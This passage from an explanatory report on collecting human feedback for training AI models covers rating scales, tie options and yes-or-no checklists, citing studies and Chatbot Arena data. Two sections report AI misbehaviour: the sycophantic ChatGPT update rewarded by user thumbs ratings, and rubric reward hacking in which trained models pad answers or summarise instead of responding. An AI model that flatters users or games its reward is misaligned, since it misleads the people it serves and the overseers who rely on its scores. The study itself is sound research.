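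The two ratings therefore share about 0.28 bits, so each carries at least that much information about the preference, and possibly much more. For example, if people either like or dislike each item and press the wrong button 11.3% of the time, they will repeat their answer 80% of the time, and each rating will carry 0.49 bits about their preference.

Kluver and colleagues applied the method to an earlier experiment in which people re-rated movies on different scales. The bound was 0.423 bits for the two-point scale, 0.825 for the six-point scale and 0.813 for the ten-point scale. Six points carried nearly twice as much measurable information as two, and ten carried no more than six. The six-point scale ran from −3 to +3 without a zero, so each rating recorded a direction and one of three strengths.

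To estimate information per second, they combined these figures with Sparling and Sen's rating times. Thumbs gave 0.423 bits in 3.91 seconds, or 0.108 bits per second, and the ten-point scale gave 0.188 bits per second. Sparling and Sen didn't test a ten-point scale, but that figure implies a rating time of about 4.3 seconds, which is between their times for five stars and the slider. Even at the slider's 5.13 seconds, ten points would give 0.158 bits per second, still well above thumbs.

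These estimates are rough because the ratings and the times come from different people in different studies. Kluver and colleagues noted that nobody had yet run an experiment in which people were assigned to different scales, timed, and asked to rate the same items again later.

The method can also overestimate the information. If people remember their first rating and repeat it, the two ratings share information that has nothing to do with the preference, and the result is no longer a lower bound. The same happens if some people give high grades to everything, unless the analysis accounts for it. With few repeated ratings, the estimate also tends to be too high, especially for fine scales, which have many more combinations of first and second ratings. (A change in the preference between the two ratings has the opposite effect and makes the bound too low.)

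Comparing the bounds for two scales can also exaggerate the benefit of the finer one. In the earlier example, where noise and true quality are normally distributed with the same variance, a binary rating carries 0.28 bits, but the method would give a bound of only 0.08. An unlimited scale carries 0.50 bits, and the method would give 0.21. The unlimited scale would seem to carry about 2.5 times as much information as the binary one, when it actually carries 1.8 times as much. For the same reason, the gap between the two-point and six-point scales in the movie ratings is probably smaller than it looks.

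### Adding levels or adding raters

A developer can get more information about an output by giving the rater more levels to choose from or by asking a second rater. In the example with equal noise and quality, a second rater's binary label adds slightly more information than going from two levels to five, but the second rater has to read everything the first one read.

For the long answers in CH-Wang and colleagues' experiment, the difference in time and effort is large. Suppose that each label carries as much information as in that example, and that a graded comparison takes 10% longer than a plain choice, which is at the high end of the measured figures.

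| Labels collected | Time | Information | Bits per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One binary comparison | 419 s | 0.28 bits | 2.4 |
| Two binary comparisons of the same pair | 838 s | 0.48 bits | 2.0 |
| One five-level comparison | 461 s | 0.44 bits | 3.4 |

The five-level label is the better choice unless it takes about 58% longer than the binary one. That would mean adding four minutes to a 419-second comparison, or 2.3 seconds to a four-second comparison of video clips. The extra 2.3 seconds is possible if raters hesitate between grades.

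These figures depend on raters applying the cut points consistently and on the developer using the grades. They also leave out some benefits of a second rater that adding levels can't provide. A second rater may notice an error that the first one missed, and disagreement between the two can show that the instructions are unclear. For long outputs, a sensible compromise is to collect grades from everyone and give a sample to a second rater.

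### Feedback that users volunteer

The calculation is different for thumbs buttons in a chat product. Users read the answer for their own purposes, so the developer doesn't pay for the reading. But users don't have to respond, and fewer may do so if the question takes longer to answer. How much the developer learns depends on both the response rate and the information in each response.

Response rates can be very low. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes how people used Cider Chat, a programming assistant, over nine weeks. The 372 users in the sample had about 36,000 exchanges with it and rated about 200 of them, or 0.6%. If they had rated one more exchange in every thousand, the developer would have had 18% more labels.

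Developers can also look for feedback in what users write next. In the Cider Chat data, this approach could cover about 67% of conversations, compared with 2% for the thumbs buttons. But most messages contain little emotion, and only about 0.23% of exchanges had an extremely positive or negative message, which is less than the share with a thumbs rating. Praise is especially rare, because satisfied users often just leave. In the conversations studied in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), only 1.25% of user messages were positive feedback.

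The people who click are also unlikely to be typical. According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), 75.7% of the ratings users gave Anthropic's Claude in October 2024 were thumbs up, and 73.4% in November. The share of answers users liked may be different, because users who are mildly satisfied or annoyed may not bother to click. The unrated answers may well include most of the middling ones, which are where a finer scale would be useful.

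It's unclear how many responses a finer scale would lose. Sparling and Sen's respondents rated about 8% fewer items with the slider than with thumbs, but they had agreed to fill in a survey and earned points for doing it well. Users in the middle of other work might be put off more easily.

Peska and Balcar (2022), in *The Effect of Feedback Granularity on Recommender Systems Performance*, studied how the scale and number of ratings affect systems that recommend movies and books. They converted existing ratings to coarser scales, separately deleted between 5% and 50% of the ratings at random, and trained four common recommendation algorithms on the results. Finer scales helped some algorithms a little, but in most cases losing even a small share of the ratings had a larger effect. They conclude that simple scales are better if they bring in more responses.

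This seems to contradict Kluver and colleagues, whose figures imply that a ten-point scale would be worth using even if it lost almost half the responses. But they measured the information in the ratings, while Peska and Balcar measured how good the recommendations were. Peska and Balcar suspect that their algorithms could separate items a user somewhat liked from irrelevant ones, but not from items the user loved. The ratings in their data also clustered at a few values, so finer grades could add less information.

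Their result may not carry over fully to AI feedback. People mostly watch movies they expect to like, so the fact that someone rated a movie is itself evidence of their taste. A chatbot's developer learns much less from the fact that someone clicked. Deleting ratings at random is also less harmful than losing them in a real product, where the users who stop responding may differ from those who continue.

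A developer can use both kinds of scale by showing thumbs first and asking for more detail only after the user has clicked. The developer then has the first answer even if the user skips the second question, but users who learn to expect that question may stop clicking. Thumbs are a good default for volunteered feedback, while paid raters who have just read a long answer should usually give a grade.

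### Bias in what users reward

More clicks and finer grades don't help if users reward the wrong thing. Before the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT sycophantic, OpenAI let a small number of users try the new model and looked at their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The users seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company released the update because of the positive results. It began withdrawing the update three days later.

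Suppose flattery makes an answer seem better than it is. Users will click thumbs up more often or give more stars, so training on either kind of rating rewards flattery. Adding levels or users only gives the developer a more precise estimate of the inflated value. A five-star scale would help only with users who notice the flattery and take off a star, but who would still have clicked thumbs up on a binary scale.

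Thumbs ratings can still help developers find faults. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so developers can review those answers even if they don't train on the thumbs-up ratings. But users are unlikely to click thumbs down on an answer that flatters them, so developers need another way to find sycophancy.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the problem, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That changes what the label measures, because a user who liked being told that a business plan was brilliant might rate the same answer much lower a month later. A thumbs-down would be enough to record that change.

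## Whether to allow ties and "not sure" answers

A rater who compares two chatbot answers may not find either better. The developer can offer a button for saying so or make the rater choose anyway. Survey researchers face a similar decision when they put a midpoint such as "neither agree nor disagree" on a scale, and have found that many people choose it for reasons other than holding a middle view.

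### Four meanings of a middle answer

| What the rater means | What the answer shows | What the developer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The outputs are about equal | The difference in quality is small | Train the reward model to score them close together |
| Both are bad | Both fall below the rater's standard, though one may be much worse | Record a low absolute rating for each |
| I can't tell | The rater lacks the knowledge to judge | Send the pair to another rater |
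| I don't want to think about it | Nothing about the outputs | Discard the label and check the rater's other work |

If one button covers all four and the developer counts it as a tie, the reward model treats every press as evidence that the outputs are equally good. Suppose one of two answers about tax law contains a serious error, and the rater knows too little to notice it. The rater presses the button, training pulls the two scores together, and the reward model learns that the error doesn't matter.

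A middle answer can often mean "don't know." *Middle alternatives revisited* describes a 2008 survey of 3,113 people in Britain, each of whom answered a question about the European Commission, nanotechnology or genetically modified food. Interviewers asked everyone who chose the "neither/nor" midpoint what they meant. Depending on the question, only 16%, 13% or 25% of them had an opinion in the middle. Most of the others had no opinion.

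These people claimed more interest in the subject than those who had openly said "don't know", which suggests they were embarrassed to admit ignorance. In a follow-up survey, printing "don't know" on the answer card didn't reduce the number of midpoint answers. The survey deliberately used obscure topics, so the problem is probably smaller elsewhere. But expert raters may feel the same embarrassment, since the developer is paying them for their knowledge.

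Conversely, a "not sure" button without a tie button will collect some ties. *Scale Sensitive Response Behavior* lists reasons other than ignorance for choosing "don't know", and one is having a neutral view when the scale has no neutral answer.

Chatbot Arena has separate buttons for "tie" and "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analyzed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on models that stayed the same throughout. For a given pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of ties didn't change. In 14 pairs with many votes in both years, "both are bad" rose from 15.5% to 23.3% of votes. The same voters became harsher over time, probably because newer models had raised their expectations, although their questions may also have become harder in ways the data don't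 record.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu model a voter as rejecting both answers when even the better one falls below a personal threshold. "Both are bad" is therefore an absolute rating, even though voters give it during a comparison. If the site had used a single button for all ties, its operators would have seen ties become more common and might have concluded that the models were hard to tell apart. The extra "both are bad" votes also replaced votes for a winner, so the site lost those preferences. A checkbox for "neither is acceptable", separate from the choice between A and B, would have recorded both the preference and the rejection.

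### A model with a tie band

P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper extended the Bradley–Terry model to ties in 1967. In threshold form, the rater picks A if the perceived difference in quality is above t and B if it is below −t, and anything in between is a tie. For a true difference of d, the chances are

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(d − t))

P(B) = 1 / (1 + e^(d + t))

P(tie) = 1 − P(A) − P(B)

Suppose A is better by 0.5 and the tie band runs from −0.5 to 0.5. The rater picks A half the time, because noise is as likely to raise the perceived difference above 0.5 as to lower it below 0.5. The rater picks B only if noise lowers the difference by more than 1, which has probability 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27. That leaves about 0.23 for a tie. With t = 0, ties disappear and the formulas become the Bradley–Terry model.

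Roger Davidson's 1970 model makes the chance of a tie proportional to the square root of the product of the two winning chances, rather than using an explicit band. This keeps the ratio of A's wins to B's wins the same as in the Bradley–Terry model, so a developer who discards the ties still infers the right difference between A and B from the remaining votes.

Under Rao and Kupper's model, discarding ties exaggerates the difference. The table shows the difference a developer would infer by fitting the Bradley–Terry model when the true difference is 0.5. With the wider band, raters call two equal outputs a tie half the time.

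| How the developer handles near-equal pairs | Band of ±0.5 (23% ties) | Band of ±1.1 (48% ties) |
|---|---|---|
| No tie button; raters follow their slight preference | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| No tie button; raters who perceive a tie flip a coin | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Tie button; each tie counts as half a vote for each side | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Tie button; ties discarded | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Christiano and colleagues counted ties as half votes, and the HelpSteer2 team discarded them. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) tried both on Chatbot Arena data and also found that counting ties made some of the differences between models look smaller. Neither method changes which output comes out ahead, so the choice matters mainly to developers who need to know how much better it is. Fitting the tie model to all three answers gives the correct 0.50.

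### The case for making raters choose

The first two rows of the table differ only in what raters do when the outputs seem nearly equal. A rater who perceives a difference of 0.2 in A's favor would call a tie if allowed to, and would otherwise pick A. One such choice is weak evidence that A is better, but many together can give strong evidence. If the true difference is 0.2, A should win about 550 of 1,000 forced comparisons, which would be very unlikely if the outputs were equal.

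Raters seem to have some of these slight preferences, since HelpSteer2's raters often preferred one of two answers they had rated equally helpful. But Meta's reward model did little better than chance on the pairs marked "negligibly better/unsure", so raters may have made many of those choices almost at random.

Evidence from survey experiments is also mixed. *Middle alternatives revisited* describes early studies in which Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found that removing the midpoint hardly changed the split among the other answers. If the people who would have chosen the midpoint had answered at random, lopsided splits should have moved toward 50–50. Neil Malhotra and colleagues (2009) asked people at the midpoint which way they leaned. Using these answers didn't make the scale more valid, and counting the leaners with people who had weakly favored a side made it less valid.

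The other argument for forced choice is that a middle option encourages people to put in less effort. Survey researchers call this satisficing, which means settling for an acceptable answer to avoid the work of finding the best one. *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality* (Krosnick and colleagues, 2002) used nine experiments from three household surveys and found that people with the least education were the most likely to choose no-opinion options. Offering the option reduced the number of usable answers without improving their quality. Many survey organizations stopped offering it.

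Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, tested this advice online. They asked 4,810 people in the US whether they supported or opposed eight policies, and gave a randomly chosen half of them a "don't know" option. The option changed estimated support on only some issues, generally by one to three percentage points. It did so mainly on issues that get little attention and among people who knew little about politics. One respondent who had to answer a question about estate tax wrote that the answer should count as "forced and therefore invalid".

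For AI feedback, this suggests that a "can't judge" button is most useful on specialized prompts and for raters without the relevant knowledge. On everyday prompts, it may mostly give raters a way to skip work. Raters who earn a fixed amount per label are probably more tempted to do this than people answering a survey.

Removing the middle option may make some careless raters look again, but others will click A or B at random, and those clicks look exactly like real preferences. A rater who marks 60% of pairs as ties within a few seconds is much easier to catch.

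### Evidence from learning with ties

*Active Comparison Based Learning Incorporating User Uncertainty and Noise* (Holladay, Javdani and colleagues, 2016) describes a system designed to learn a person's preferences for a robot's movements from as few questions as possible. The algorithm treats an uncertain answer as evidence that the two options differ by less than some amount, the width of the tie band. It allows for several possible widths because people differ in when they feel uncertain. It stops asking questions once it has learned the person's preferences, even if the width is still unclear.

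Holladay and colleagues tested the algorithm by asking people which of two lines was longer, a question with a known answer. They considered labeling the third button "I am not sure" or "About equal", and expected the wording to affect how well people did. They used "About equal" in the comparison with forced choice, where the algorithm needed fewer questions with three answers than with two.

Kagrecha and colleagues slightly overstate this result when they cite it as reaching the same performance with fewer questions. Holladay and colleagues describe the accuracy as nearly the same, and the Stanford course slides *Active Learning*, by Sharkov, Ahmad and Jeewajee, summarize it as slightly lower. The reduction in questions also depends on choosing each question based on earlier answers, which a developer who labels a fixed set of pairs can't do. Lines also differ only in length, so "about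 equal" is much less ambiguous for two lines than for two essays.

For language models, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) worked out in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* that if people flip a coin whenever they perceive a tie, the inferred difference is always too small, as in the second row of the table. Collecting more data doesn't help. The absolute error grows with the true difference up to a limit, which is 0.12 for a band of ±0.5 and 0.51 for a band of ±1.1. Small differences are therefore underestimated by the largest percentage.

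Liu and colleagues then used their formula to correct for this on Anthropic's data, which contain no ties. In a very small language model trained with DPO, the correction raised accuracy on held-out pairs from 53.3% to 60.4%. A larger model trained with the correction won 55.8% of comparisons against one trained without it according to one AI judge, and 53.7% according to another.

Ties probably don't explain these gains. The best results came from assuming a band of ±1.6, which implies that people would call two equal answers a tie two-thirds of the time. A band that wide should produce far more ties than Liu and colleagues found when they had two AI models mark the ties in the same data. Of more than 160,000 pairs, one model marked 847 and the other marked 3,553, or about 2%. The correction also works much like the margin in Llama 2, so it may have helped for reasons unrelated to ties.

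Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, compared ways of training on ties. They had a language model write 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic measure of quality. The best and worst translations made a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores made a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO training, with the slightly better translation marked as the winner, made the trained model's translations worse. Adding the tied pairs did not make the translations worse when the team labeled them as ties and replaced the Bradley–Terry formula with Rao and Kupper's or Davidson's.

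The tie models didn't translate noticeably better than a model trained on clear pairs alone. But they reached the same quality while staying closer to the original model, and they were much better at recognizing ties. The model trained only on clear pairs correctly classified 87% of new clear pairs but only 33% of new ties. With Rao and Kupper's model, the figures were 75% and 72%.

Without ties in its training data, a reward model can also give equally good outputs very different rewards. The differences in reward between tied translations had a standard deviation of 13.2 for the model trained on clear pairs and 1.3 for the Rao–Kupper version. *Reward Lightning* (2026) gives this problem as the reason for using a tie model to score AI-generated videos. It could cause harm in reinforcement learning, where the model being trained would be rewarded for differences in quality that don't exist.

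Chen, Yang and colleagues set the width of the band by hand, as does *Reward Lightning*. *Beyond Binary Preferences* instead learns the cut points from the labels, which is safer if a developer doesn't know how readily raters declare ties. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024), reward models trained on three-level labels, which include a tie option, also did better than those trained on binary labels, but the labels were simulated.

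Nearly all of this evidence on language models comes from ties that a computer assigned, and AI judges use ties very differently from people. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026), people marked 14–18% of pairs of arguments as ties, depending on which quality they were judging. AI judges marked 63–74% as ties for some qualities and prompts, though larger models declared fewer. Gains from AI-labeled ties may therefore not carry over to human-labeled ones.

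### Do ties mean that the outputs are equal?

Studies of human votes on Chatbot Arena seem to disagree about what a tie means. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, the median share of ties was 11.4% across pairs of models and 21.1% for closely matched pairs, as a statistical model of ties predicts. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, found that the gap between two models' overall ratings made almost no difference to the chance of a tie. Ties were 37% more likely on very easy questions and 35% more likely on highly objective ones. Ignoring ties when updating the models' ratings made predictions of later votes 1–3% more accurate, even though those votes included ties.

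Part of the disagreement may come from counting different kinds of votes as draws. Draws make up 30–40% of the votes that Tang and colleagues use, which is about the share of ordinary ties plus the 17% or so of "both are bad" votes. If they did combine the two, one would expect draws to be only weakly linked to how close the answers are in quality, because a "both are bad" vote depends on how good the better answer is, not on the gap between the answers.

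The other part is the difference between comparing models and comparing their outputs. A strong chatbot and a weak one will both say that the capital of France is Paris. A tie is the right label for those two answers, but it makes the chatbots look equally good. People ranking chatbots may therefore do better to ignore such ties, as Tang and colleagues recommend, but a reward model scores individual answers and can learn from the ties.

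### Why three-point attitude scales don't settle the question

Three-point scales did poorly in several of the attitude studies, and in Duane Alwin's analysis they were less reliable than two-point scales. *Middle alternatives revisited* reports that Alwin attributed this to the ambiguity of the midpoint. For example, a person with no opinion on nanotechnology can truthfully say "neither important nor unimportant". Someone who has just read two answers and presses "about equal" is more likely to think they are about equal, especially if there is a separate button for "can't judge".

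The midpoint of a comparison scale also means "no difference" to every rater, so it can't be off-center the way the midpoint of an absolute scale can. Raters can still disagree about how small a difference must be to count as a tie.

Developers who test a tie button should expect raw agreement between raters to fall even if the labels improve. In the example with a difference of 0.5 and a band of ±0.5, two raters agree 53% of the time when they must choose and 38% of the time when they can also call a tie. But the three-way label contains more information about the size of the difference. For two equal outputs, it is 88% as efficient as an exact report of what the rater perceived, compared with 75% for a binary choice. These efficiencies assume that raters apply the same band each time and that the developer fits a tie model.

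### Choosing the buttons

A good default for comparisons is to offer A, B and "about equal", with a separate "can't judge" button and a checkbox for "neither is acceptable". Raters who choose "about equal" to avoid thinking won't report that they are doing so, so the developer has to identify them by how quickly and how often they choose it. If the developer plans to discard ties and needs only the direction of the preference, forced choice is simpler and captures any slight preferences raters have.

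A developer who isn't sure whether those slight preferences are real can let raters declare a tie and then ask which output they would pick if they had to. If different raters pick the same output much more than half the time, their picks are worth keeping, though raters can also agree because they share a bias, such as a liking for longer outputs. If they agree only half the time, their picks are no better than chance and the developer should treat the pairs as ties.

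For absolute ratings, the wording of the middle option matters more. "Fine" or "acceptable" describes the output, but a rater who has no idea might also choose "neither good nor bad". *Middle alternatives revisited* recommends asking people who choose an ambiguous midpoint what they meant. Asking all of them would be expensive, but asking a sample would show roughly how many meant "don't know".

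## Splitting one judgement into several yes-or-no questions

A developer who wants more detail than a thumbs up or down can ask raters several yes-or-no questions about the same output and add up the answers, instead of adding levels to a single question. The total is an absolute rating. Researchers usually call the list of questions a checklist or a rubric, and each question a criterion.

### One answer, five questions

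Suppose someone who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. The chatbot replies that ibuprofen works well for headaches, gives the standard dose, and advises seeing a doctor if the headache lasts more than a few days. It doesn't mention that taking ibuprofen with warfarin can cause serious bleeding.

If raters score the answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5, one might give it a 4 for being clear and practical, while another who knows about the interaction might give it a 1. With five criteria, both raters check the same things.

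| Criterion | Met? |
|---|---|
| Warns that taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding | No |
| Suggests a safer painkiller or asking a pharmacist | No |
| Gives the standard dose of any drug it recommends | Yes |
| Says when to see a doctor | Yes |
| Is short and stays on the question | Yes |

The total is 3 out of 5. Five questions give six possible totals, from 0 to 5, so the resolution is about the same as before. But the developer can now see what was wrong with the answer. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a review of studies in health care, recommends breaking broad concepts into specific items like these, partly because evaluators in some studies struggled to tell neighboring grades apart.

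A total of 3 makes a dangerous answer look mediocre, so developers often give some criteria more weight:

score = points for the criteria met / points available

If the warning is worth 5 points, the safer alternative is worth 2 and the other criteria are worth 1 each, the score falls from 3/5 to 3/10. But the 5 points are arbitrary, and someone else could reasonably have chosen 3 or 50.

### What the extra questions add

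Adding up several answers cancels some of their errors, as in Likert's original method. The Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, gives the size of this effect.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose each answer has a variance of 1, of which r comes from real differences between outputs and 1 − r is error. When the developer adds k answers, the real parts reinforce each other and contribute k²r to the variance of the total. Independent errors partly cancel, so they contribute only k(1 − r). The reliability of the total is therefore

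k²r / (k²r + k(1 − r)) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For five questions with a reliability of 0.4 each, this gives a combined reliability of 2/2.6, or 0.77. Ten questions would give 0.87. The first four extra questions add far more reliability than the next five, and far more than extra points on a single question added in Preston and Colman's study.

The formula assumes that the questions repeatedly measure one quality, but the five criteria above measure different qualities. An answer can give the right dose and still omit the warning, so a weak correlation between criteria may reflect real differences in the output rather than rater mistakes. The formula is therefore only a rough guide for checklists like this one.

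### When one impression colors every answer

The errors may also not be independent. A rater who likes an answer overall may be more willing to say that it is short, accurate and complete. Psychologists call this the halo effect, and *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the idea to Thorndike's 1920 work.

Suppose 0.4 of each answer's variance still reflects real quality, but 0.2 comes from the rater's general impression and 0.4 is independent error. For five questions, real quality contributes 25 × 0.4 = 10 to the variance of the total, the general impression contributes 25 × 0.2 = 5, and independent errors contribute 5 × 0.4 = 2. The reliability is 10/17, or 0.59 instead of 0.77. Adding more questions can't raise it above 0.67, because the general impression doesn't average out across questions.

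A developer could easily miss this problem, because the checklist looks more reliable when raters pay less attention to the individual questions. The shared impression raises the correlation between answers to 0.6, and the Spearman–Brown formula then gives a reliability of 0.88.

Adding a second rater helps more than adding questions, because the two raters' impressions may differ. The table assumes two minutes to read an output and ten seconds to answer each question.

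| Arrangement | Rater time | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| One rater, one question | 130 s | 0.40 |
| One rater, five questions | 170 s | 0.59 |
| Two raters, five questions each | 340 s | 0.74 |
| Five raters, one question each | 650 s | 0.77 |

Two raters who each answer all five questions do almost as well as five raters who answer one each, and take about half the time. The benefit is smaller if the same things sway all the raters. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) suggests that a confident tone or complex wording may make raters more likely to believe a statement, even when they are labeling specific errors.

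Both human and AI ratings show some evidence of halo effects. In *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (2024), crowdworkers' ratings varied less when they judged several criteria at once. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) reports that GPT-4's scores for the coherence and consistency of summaries correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.32 for people's scores.

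More recent AI judges may do better, but it's hard to tell. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured how strongly scores for different traits of an essay still correlated after a statistical model had accounted for the essay's overall quality. This correlation averaged 0.26 across AI judges, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49. For the same human raters, it was between 0 and 0.26 when the model included only humans, and between 0.36 and 0.59 when the model also included AI judges. Because the choice of raters in the model changes the result this much, halo figures from different studies can't be compared.

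### Who writes the criteria and who applies them

The best-known checklist of this kind is OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), which tests chatbots on 5,000 health conversations. OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 48,000 physician-written criteria, or about ten per conversation. An AI model, GPT-4.1, checks whether an answer meets each one.

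OpenAI also had physicians apply 34 of the criteria themselves. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes the resulting 60,896 judgements. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Since 77% of the judgements were "met", two physicians each answering "met" at random 77% of the time would have disagreed in about 35% of cases. The reliability of one physician's answer is therefore a little below 0.4, so the figure in the Spearman–Brown example is realistic. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other.

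Differences in how strict the physicians were explained only 2.4% of the variation in their answers, which is encouraging for yes-or-no questions. Most of the disagreement was specific to the case. The odds that physicians disagreed more than doubled when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but real medical uncertainty did not affect them. A developer could therefore reduce disagreement a little by choosing test conversations that contain the facts a rater needs.

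Three systems from 2025 use yes-or-no criteria for training. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes a system that writes a separate checklist for each of 130,000 user instructions. Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI generated checklists for about 40,000 medical and science questions. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe NVIDIA's approach, binary flexible feedback, which starts from comments that people had already written about chatbot answers.

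| System | Who writes the criteria | Who applies them | How the answers become a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Physicians | GPT-4.1 | Weighted sum |
| *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* | An AI model, after seeing answers of varying quality | An AI model that scores each criterion from 0 to 100, plus a program where possible | Average weighted by importance |
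| Gunjal and colleagues | An AI model, usually with a reference answer | GPT-4o-mini | Weighted sum, or one rating from 1 to 10 after reading the list |
| Wang and colleagues | An AI model, from human comments | People, through their comments; then a reward model | How much more likely the reward model finds "yes" than "no" |

For NVIDIA's data, an AI model turned each comment into principles with a yes or no answer, such as "code readability: no". Wang and colleagues discarded the 13.8% of principles that a response only partially fulfilled. They also kept a principle only if the other annotators had raised a similar one, which left about 100,000 of the original 1.2 million. They chose binary answers because people disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4, and "concise" is even harder to separate from "very concise". The reward model still produces a fine-grained score because its confidence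 in a "yes" can vary.

### How checklists compare with a single rating

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* includes a fairly clean test, in which the same AI judge scored answers either with a checklist or with one overall score from 0 to 100. On InFoBench, which measures how many of a user's requirements an answer meets, a small model scored 78.1% before this training, 76.1% when trained on the overall scores, and 84.1% when trained on the checklists. Checklists also improved the model on all four other benchmarks, while every other kind of automatic feedback gave mixed results.

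A leading reward model still did better than the checklists on some measures. Training on it produced more wins on AlpacaEval, a test of general conversation (44.8% compared with 36.2%). It was also much better at predicting which of two answers was preferred, with 93% accuracy on safety questions compared with 71% for the checklists.

Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model with several kinds of reward and tested it on 1,000 HealthBench conversations.

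| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| One rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| One rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written checklist, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written checklist | 34.8% |
| AI-written checklist, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

The checklist's advantage over a plain rating is 12 points, but showing the judge a good answer accounts for almost 8 of them. In all three checklist versions, the judge read the criteria and then gave one rating from 1 to 10. These results support telling a judge what to look for, but they don't show that adding up yes-or-no answers is better than giving a grade. HealthBench is also scored with checklists, which probably favors models trained on checklists. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the relative gain over a plain rating was at most 7%.

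NVIDIA's results separate the effect of binary labels from that of using many criteria. On JudgeBench, which tests whether a reward model can pick the correct answer from a pair, a Bradley–Terry model scored 68.9%. A model trained on a single yes-or-no label for helpfulness scored 71.4%, and one trained on many principles scored 76.3%. But Wang and colleagues gave this last model the principle that best suited each category of question. When they asked it only about accuracy, its score fell to 70.9%, so the benefit on this test came from matching the principle to the category.

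They also used their method to train a chatbot, which raised its score on the Arena Hard v2 benchmark from 44.0% to 55.6%. Training with the Bradley–Terry reward model raised it only to 47.5%. This comparison somewhat favors the principles, because the reward model that applied them could reason before answering and the Bradley–Terry model couldn't.

### Answers that satisfy the list but not the person

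Missing criteria are especially harmful in training, because the model learns to produce whatever the checklist rewards. In early experiments for *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models*, the trained model sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. The team then added a criterion about addressing the request directly to every checklist.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found the same problem on a larger scale. They trained a small model on medical checklists and had three leading AI models compare its answers with those of the original model. The judges preferred the trained model for 85.8% of prompts when they used the checklist, but preferred the original for 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness,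 but 2.91 lower for conciseness and 0.85 lower for accuracy.

In the checklists examined, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, so a model trained on such checklists learns to add material. Listing what an answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could be misleading or bloated.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows that adding up the answers is part of the problem. Training on medical checklists raised a small model's score on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on a separate set of physician-written criteria, which test whether the answer makes the right decision for the user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both physician-written criteria for that case.

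In a test on the original model's answers, naming one more relevant item without discussing it raised the checklist reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

One remedy is to group related criteria and award the points only if the answer meets all of them. If the first three criteria in the warfarin example are grouped under safety, the correct dose earns nothing without the warning, and the total drops from 3 to 2. With the wording of the medical criteria unchanged, grouping raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 34.9. Having the judge read the whole list and give one overall score raised it to 36.7. Changing the weights didn't help (25.3), and neither did limiting the length of answers (27.1). Gunjal and colleagues also found that removing the importance labels made little difference, so exact weights probably matter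 less than whether meeting easy criteria can make up for missing a critical one.

Even with these remedies, the model scored far below the 54.1 it started with. AI judges produced all these scores, so we don't know how much worse patients or physicians would find the trained model's answers.

If one question groups several requirements, the judge may give credit when the answer meets only some of them. Mahmoud and colleagues found that about a third of the wrongly credited criteria had two parts, and the answer met only one. A developer can avoid this by asking about each part separately and then applying the all-or-nothing rule.

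### What checklists cost human raters

Medical schools have long used both checklists and overall ratings to examine students, with mixed results. In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, the checklist had poor reliability and a correlation of only 0.19 with examiners' overall ratings. The overall ratings predicted knowledge test scores better than the checklist did (0.27 compared with 0.14). *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* found the checklist more reliable, but the checklist items used five-point scales instead of yes or no. It also notes that overall ratings take less time, so examiners can assess more cases.

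The extra time varies for AI outputs. Ticking reasons and highlighting passages added little time to CH-Wang and colleagues' comparisons, but the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* took much longer to score a document against criteria than to compare two documents. The extra time probably depends on whether the criteria match what raters would have checked anyway. Someone also has to write the criteria, which is a lot of work if experts have to write a separate list for every prompt.

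### Requirements and taste

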